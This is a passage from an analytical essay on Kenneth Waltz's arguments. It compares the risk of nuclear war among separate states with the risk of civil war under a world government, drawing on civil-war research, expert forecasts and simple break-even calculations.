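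### Who rebels

Research on civil wars gives a better idea of which members might fight a world government. Lars-Erik Cederman, Andreas Wimmer and Brian Min studied ethnic groups around the world from 1946 to 2005. They found that groups shut out of central government were more likely to rebel, especially if they were large, had recently lost power or had fought before. How a government treats its groups seems to matter more than how many there are, which may help explain why Fearon and Laitin found that diversity alone did not make civil war more likely.

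By these measures, a great power that joined a world government and then lost influence over it would be likely to rebel, because it would be large, its people would remember being independent, and it might still have an army. Guaranteeing every great power a share in the central government could reduce this risk, but the same researchers found that groups sharing power are more likely to fight among themselves when there are many of them. A world government might therefore have to choose between denying a share to powers that could rebel and including so many that they could not get along.

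Local self-government may help a world government avoid civil war. Switzerland's Catholic conservatives had no seat in the national executive until 1891, but they ran their own cantons and did not rebel again. Cederman and other colleagues found in 2015 that regional self-government helps to prevent civil war where there has been no fighting, but is often not enough by itself after a war. A world government would have to grant self-government from the start, but its members would include many old enemies.

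### From cantons to continents

All this evidence is hard to apply to the whole world. The Swiss war was short because one side was clearly stronger and neither could do much damage. A world government facing an alliance of seven rebellious states could not expect to defeat them in four weeks if even one had nuclear weapons, and it would probably have to let them secede.

The political scientist William Riker argued in 1964 that states form federations because they face a military threat or hope to gain strength against others. The Americans feared Britain, and Western Europe feared the Soviet Union. Fear of nuclear war might replace fear of an outside enemy, but it has not done so in more than 80 years. It also works differently, because it makes states afraid of their neighbours' weapons, whereas an outside enemy makes them want their neighbours as well-armed allies.

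The European Union's peaceful record may be the hardest to repeat. Its members let Britain leave partly because none of them expected a British attack. If China or the United States left a nuclear union, the other members would have to consider whether it was leaving to rearm. They would be safest if they attacked before it had built its first bombs, so great powers might be the members least able to rely on a right to leave.

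## Weighing nuclear war against global civil war

In 1981 Waltz compared a world in which great powers have conventional weapons and fight more often with one in which they have nuclear weapons and fight less often but more destructively. Both were worlds of separate states, and he never compared the danger of nuclear war with the danger of a world civil war. He accepted that people who feared the world's destruction might prefer the conventional world, but he thought this choice had "effectively disappeared" when the United States built atomic bombs. He also admitted that "we can never have a guarantee" of nuclear peace.

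States without nuclear weapons can still choose whether to acquire them. Waltz thought that without them, some of these states might run a high risk of debilitating conventional wars. Whether they should accept rarer but worse wars instead depends on how bad the conventional wars would be.

### Rarer wars and worse ones

Suppose two rivals without nuclear weapons fight every 20 years and lose 10,000 people each time, somewhat more than India and Pakistan lost in 1965. That comes to 50,000 deaths a century. Suppose also that nuclear weapons would prevent all of these wars, but that a nuclear war between them would kill 10 million people. The weapons then save lives only if the chance of nuclear war is below 0.5 per cent a century, or about one in 20,000 each year.

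Great powers have more to gain from nuclear weapons because their conventional wars are so much deadlier. Suppose that without them, great powers would fight one war a century on the scale of the Second World War, with 60 million deaths, and that a nuclear war would kill 600 million. Nuclear weapons would then save lives on average if the chance of nuclear war were below 10 per cent a century, or about 0.1 per cent a year.

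Waltz drew most of his evidence from the superpowers, but few other rivals fight wars nearly as large as a third world war would have been. His argument works better for enemies like Iran and Iraq, whose war in the 1980s killed perhaps half a million people. If two such countries would otherwise fight a war of that size every 50 years, and a nuclear war between them would kill 10 million people, they could also accept about a 0.1 per cent risk of nuclear war each year without raising the expected number of deaths.

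These sums leave out people in other countries. Waltz thought the spread of nuclear weapons added little danger for the rest of the world, because the great powers would stay out of other countries' nuclear wars, and states with few weapons would do less damage to others even if they destroyed themselves. He considered radioactive fallout, but he wrote just before scientists suggested that smoke from burning cities could cool the climate and ruin harvests, an effect they called nuclear winter. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated that famine after a nuclear war between India and Pakistan could kill more than two billion people. Other researchers think much less smoke would reach the upper atmosphere. Even if Xia's estimate has only a one in ten chance of being right, it adds 200 million expected deaths to such a war, 20 times the number in the example.

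In *Nuclear War as a Global Catastrophic Risk*, Scouras (2019) considers the likelihood and consequences of nuclear war highly uncertain. He calls nuclear war a global catastrophic risk but rejects the claim that it threatens humanity's existence.

### Putting numbers on the trade-off

Anyone who compares nuclear war with world civil war on Waltz's behalf has to supply numbers he never gave. Let a be the chance of nuclear war each year if states stay separate, and assume that it never changes. The chance of at least one nuclear war in T years is then

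1 − (1 − a)^T.

Suppose that setting up a world government carries a one-off 20 per cent risk of a civil war as bad as a nuclear war, and that the world is safe from both afterwards. Over a century, a world government then reduces the total danger if the annual risk of nuclear war without one is above about 0.22 per cent. Over 20 years, that annual risk has to be above about 1.1 per cent, because there are fewer years of avoided nuclear risk to offset the initial danger.

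People who agree about every risk can therefore still disagree about world government if they look different distances ahead. If the annual chance of nuclear war is 0.5 per cent, the chance of one is about 10 per cent over 20 years and 39 per cent over a century. Somebody should then accept a 20 per cent risk of civil war if they look a century ahead, but not if they look only 20 years ahead. Few governments plan even that far, which is another reason to expect states to stay separate, even if their citizens' grandchildren would be safer under a world government.

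Other assumptions also change how high the nuclear risk has to be before a world government makes the world safer:

| Assumption | Break-even annual nuclear risk over 100 years | Over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 20% risk of an equally bad civil war, then safety | 0.22% | 1.1% |
| The same, but the civil war would be half as bad | 0.11% | 0.5% |
| The same, but the civil war would be twice as bad | 0.51% | 2.5% |
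| Equally bad, with a further 0.1% risk of civil war every year afterwards | 0.32% | 1.2% |
| Equally bad, but half the attempts that avoid civil war still fail to produce a government | 0.40% | 2.0% |

In the long run, the continuing risk of civil war matters most. If a is 0.25 per cent and the world government is perfectly safe once it exists, it takes about 89 years to make up for the initial 20 per cent risk. With a continuing risk of 0.1 per cent a year, it takes nearly 150 years. If the continuing risk is as high as a, a world government never makes up for the risk of creating it. Supporters of world government therefore have to show both that people could set it up without a war and that it would be more peaceful each year than a world of nuclear states.

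These figures include only wars, so someone who also fears that a world government would become a tyranny should require a higher risk of nuclear war before accepting such a government.

### How likely is nuclear war?

In *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) surveyed 110 nuclear specialists and 41 "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting political events. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people by 2045. The median answer was 5 per cent among specialists, 1 per cent among superforecasters and 10 per cent in a sample of the American public.

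If the risk is constant, these answers come to about 0.25 per cent a year for the specialists, 0.05 for the superforecasters and 0.5 for the public, or roughly 22, 5 and 39 per cent over a century. The specialists' figure is close to the break-even point in the first row of the table.

On the same figures, someone who agrees with the median specialist should accept a perfectly safe world government only if setting it up carries less than a 22 per cent risk of an equally bad civil war. For someone who agrees with the superforecasters, that risk would have to be below 5 per cent. A fairly small chance that world government would lead to civil war is therefore enough to support Waltz's conclusion.

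Estimates in earlier surveys varied more widely. In 1997 the median specialist in a study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock put the chance that somebody would use nuclear weapons in combat within 50 years at 29 per cent, or about 0.7 per cent a year. In 2005 a survey for Senator Richard Lugar found a median forecast of 20 per cent for a nuclear attack within ten years, or 2.2 per cent a year. No attack came, but that is weak evidence against a forecast that gave an 80 per cent chance of none. The estimates vary partly because the surveys asked about different events. A single bomb would have counted as an attack in the 2005 survey, while Williams and colleagues asked about at least 10 million deaths.

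After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the forecasting organisation Metaculus asked forecasters to estimate the risk of a full-scale nuclear war starting that year. According to *Russia-Ukraine Conflict*, they put the risk at 0.35 per cent, which they thought was similar to the annual risk during the Cold War. They considered an accident or a false alarm the most likely cause of nuclear escalation.

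Another method is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that would lead to war. Martin Hellman, an engineer at Stanford, did this in 2008. He counted three events in 50 years, or 6 per cent a year, that could have started a crisis like the Cuban missile crisis, and assumed that one in three such events would do so. He put the chance that such a crisis would lead somebody to use a nuclear weapon at 10 to 50 per cent, and gave the same range for the chance that this use would lead to full-scale war. Multiplying these numbers gives an annual risk of between 0.02 and 0.5 per cent.

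Fault-tree models use the same idea but trace the combinations of failures that could cause a disaster. In 2013 Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler built one for an accidental war between the United States and Russia after a false alarm. Their 90 per cent range for the annual probability of such a war was about 0.02 to 7 per cent. The top of that range is implausible after 77 years without a nuclear war, but the rest is consistent with almost any view of world government. The model makes its assumptions easy to see, but somebody still has to guess how likely a president is to believe a false alarm.

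Newer work has not narrowed the range much. Harvard Kennedy School's *Risk of large-scale nuclear war* (2025) presents the same medians of 5 and 1 per cent, so it isn't a second estimate. It presents them as a complement to formal models, wargames and other methods.

We have good reason to distrust all these numbers. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for forecasters' skill comes from questions about the next one to six months, and that forecasts of catastrophes have sometimes differed by several orders of magnitude. Specialists may also have chosen their work because they were already worried about nuclear war. But we still have to judge the risk even if we refuse to estimate it. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) points out in a pilot study that forecasting influences policy whether or not decision-makers call it forecasting.

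### Why nobody has a comparable figure for world civil war

Crises and false alarms, the early steps towards nuclear war, have happened often enough to count, but there is no similar record for a world civil war because no world government has ever existed. Forecasters could guess at the risk, but nobody could check their guesses unless a world government came into existence. The risk would also depend on the government's constitution. Deudney's union, with no weapons ready for use at the centre, might be much less likely to cause a war than Craig's world state with its nuclear monopoly.

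The rate of ordinary civil wars gives a very rough starting point for estimating the risk of a global one. In Fearon and Laitin's data, the average country had about a 1.7 per cent chance of a new civil war each year. At that rate, a world government would have an 82 per cent chance of at least one within a century. Rich and stable countries have far fewer civil wars. The United States has had one in the 237 years since its constitution took effect, a rate of about 0.4 per cent a year.

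Even that is higher than the median specialist's estimate for nuclear war, which supports Waltz's argument. But one war is too few to establish a rate, and most civil wars kill far fewer than 10 million people. A world government could survive many small rebellions and still prevent more deaths than it caused. The comparison depends on the chance of a war between its largest members, and the history of ordinary countries is little help in estimating that.

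### How nuclear spread affects the comparison

Waltz's two conclusions support each other if he is right that more nuclear states would make war less likely. Staying separate would become less dangerous as nuclear weapons spread, so states would have less reason to risk a world government. But if the spread of nuclear weapons makes nuclear war more likely, following his advice about them would strengthen the case for the world government he opposed.

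Most specialists seem to disagree with Waltz about the spread of nuclear weapons. In 2024, before Israel and the United States attacked Iran, Williams and colleagues asked specialists how an Iranian bomb would affect their forecasts. The median specialist thought it would increase the risk of a nuclear catastrophe by half. An increase from 5 to 7.5 per cent by 2045 would raise the risk over a century from 22 to about 31 per cent. Somebody who believed this forecast should accept a risk of civil war of about 31 per cent to set up a safe world government.

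Waltz could fairly object that the question covered only deaths from nuclear weapons, so it left out any conventional wars that an Iranian bomb might prevent. He could also object that it was about how high the risk would be if Iran had the bomb, rather than how much risk the bomb would add. These differ partly because Iran would be more likely to build a bomb in a world that was already becoming more dangerous. When Williams and colleagues asked about policies in a later survey, they told people to count only the effects of the policy itself.

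### Can Waltz promise a lasting peace?

Craig thinks Waltz cannot promise a lasting nuclear peace while holding that anarchy makes war recur. He adds the political scientist John Mearsheimer's criticism that Waltz had to blame great wars on reckless leaders, because he assumed that states mainly want to survive, which gives them little reason to start such wars. If recklessness caused the great wars of the past, Waltz has to assume that no leader of a nuclear state will ever be that reckless again.

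Waltz's best defence is that his theory predicts war somewhere among states, not between any particular pair. Wars between states without the bomb, or small wars over places that deterrence does not cover, would be enough to fulfil that prediction. He also never claimed that the risk among nuclear states was zero, only that it "approaches zero", and how close matters a great deal. If the annual risk stayed at 0.01 per cent, the chance of a nuclear war in the next century would be only 1 per cent.

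This defence removes the contradiction, but it also shows how little the theory contributes to Waltz's optimism. The theory does not imply a risk of 0.01 per cent rather than 1 per cent. Waltz thought the risk was very low because of how he expected frightened leaders to behave, and other structural realists can reasonably expect them to behave differently.

Craig accepts that Waltz's advice on nuclear war is fairly consistent in that Waltz clearly favoured whatever he thought would prevent it. His practical objection is that being wrong "just once" would be catastrophic, because a general nuclear war would be so destructive. The same objection applies to Craig's world state, since losing control of the world's only nuclear arsenal once could also be catastrophic. In his essay on the world state, Craig recognises that trying to end the nuclear danger may make nuclear war more likely.

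### Nuclear weapons in a civil war

Waltz's warning about civil war is also in tension with his confidence in deterrence. If nuclear states are too afraid of retaliation to fight over anything vital, they should be too afraid to fight over a world government, as long as they still have their weapons. Waltz published the warning in 1979, and his 1981 paper on nuclear spread does not return to it.

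In 1981 Waltz did consider civil wars within a single nuclear state. He doubted that domestic rivals for power would find anyone to aim nuclear weapons at. He allowed that one side might still bomb the other's stronghold, but said this would be "a national tragedy" and not an international one. He thought such an attack was less likely to lead to a wider nuclear war than any other use of nuclear weapons he could imagine, because the United States, the Soviet Union and others would have strong reasons to issue warnings and assert control.

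Events since then have mostly supported him. Hard-liners detained Mikhail Gorbachev during a coup attempt in August 1991 and cut off his communications, including his link to the Soviet nuclear forces. The Soviet Union broke up four months later, leaving strategic nuclear weapons in Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan. Nobody fired them, and by the end of 1996 the other three countries had sent theirs to Russia. In June 2023 the mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin sent an armed column towards Moscow, and again nobody used nuclear weapons. But none of these struggles became a long war between large armies, so they did not fully test his claim.

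Waltz's reasons for calm would not apply to a world civil war. Factions based in North America and East Asia would know exactly where to aim, no outside power could warn or restrain them, and the tragedy would affect everyone. Waltz was writing about single countries, so this doesn't make him inconsistent. The difference helps his case against world government, because when a country falls into civil war today, other countries remain at peace and can try to contain it.

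Armed factions in a global civil war might also deter each other as states do. An ordinary civil war lacks the outside attacker and undisputed territory that Waltz thought deterrence needed, because the two sides often live in the same cities and both claim the whole country. Each side may also doubt whether its missile crews will obey. But if the former United States and the former China came into conflict over a world government, each would have its own territory and people. If both had kept secure nuclear forces, they would probably deter each other much as they do now, and the world government would break up without a major war.

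Members that had given up their weapons would have no such protection. If the world government held the only arsenal, a faction that seized it would face no retaliation, so every faction would have a reason to seize it first. If the arsenal no longer existed, a civil war could begin with conventional weapons and become a race to build the first bomb. A world government would therefore have to either leave its members with weapons that let them defy it or disarm them and remove the fear that might have kept them from fighting.

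This is the best defence of Waltz's warning, but it also suggests that no single figure can describe the risk. A civil war might be unlikely but nuclear if the members keep their weapons, and more likely but less destructive if they disarm. A 5 per cent chance of a nuclear civil war carries as much expected harm as a 50 per cent chance of a conventional one that is a tenth as bad. If either risk replaced the 20 per cent in the table's first row, the break-even nuclear risk over a century would be about 0.05 per cent a year. That is roughly the superforecasters' estimate, so a world government would look about evenly balanced on their figures and worthwhile on the specialists'.

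### Management by the great powers

Waltz also saw a middle course between leaving states to themselves and putting a government over them. In the last chapter of *Theory of International Politics*, he argued that the United States and the Soviet Union could together manage some of the world's common problems, which Craig notes included avoiding war. Craig compares this to the way a few dominant firms can cooperate in an industry.

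The idea depends on a few powers receiving a large share of the benefits. Suppose a common project costs 100 and is worth 300 to the world, and each power benefits in proportion to its size. A power with 40 per cent of the world's resources gains 120, so it will pay for the whole project if it has to. Five powers with 16 per cent each gain only 48 apiece, so none will pay alone, and each may hope that the others will.

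The superpowers did sometimes cooperate. In 1963 they set up a direct communications link and, with Britain, agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons above ground. Probably their most ambitious joint project was the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968. It was meant to stop the spread that Waltz came to welcome. By 1981 he thought the superpowers' own sensible behavior mattered more than their keeping other countries from getting the bomb.

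Management is harder with three great powers than with two, especially in arms control. Two powers can agree to have equal forces. But if each of three powers wants as many warheads as its two rivals combined, in case they ally against it, no agreement can satisfy all three unless they all disarm completely. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026, and it never covered China, whose arsenal is growing quickly. Waltz could answer that no power needs to match two rivals, because a secure deterrent does not depend on relative numbers. The three powers could base a treaty on that idea, but the way they build weapons suggests they don't believe it.

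Groups of more than two powers have managed their relations for a time. After 1815 the five great powers of Europe consulted each other about crises and did not fight one another until the Crimean War, nearly 40 years later. Six outside powers backed the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, but it collapsed after one of them, the United States, withdrew. Cooperation in a larger group requires more powers to agree at the start and may be harder to sustain.

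Modest measures could still change the trade-off considerably. The median specialist surveyed by Williams and colleagues thought a secure communications network linking the leaders of all nuclear states would cut the risk of nuclear catastrophe by 25 per cent. Reviews in which each nuclear state looked for ways its own weapons might be used by accident were expected to cut it by 20 per cent. The specialists expected a bundle of six measures, including these two, to halve the risk. That would reduce the risk over a century implied by their estimates from 22 to about 11 per cent, which would also lower the risk of civil war worth accepting for a safe world government.

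They also gave the network and the reviews only a 15 per cent chance each of going ahead in the next few years. The network needs every nuclear state to take part, so it becomes harder to arrange as more states acquire nuclear weapons, but any state can review its own weapons without waiting for the others.
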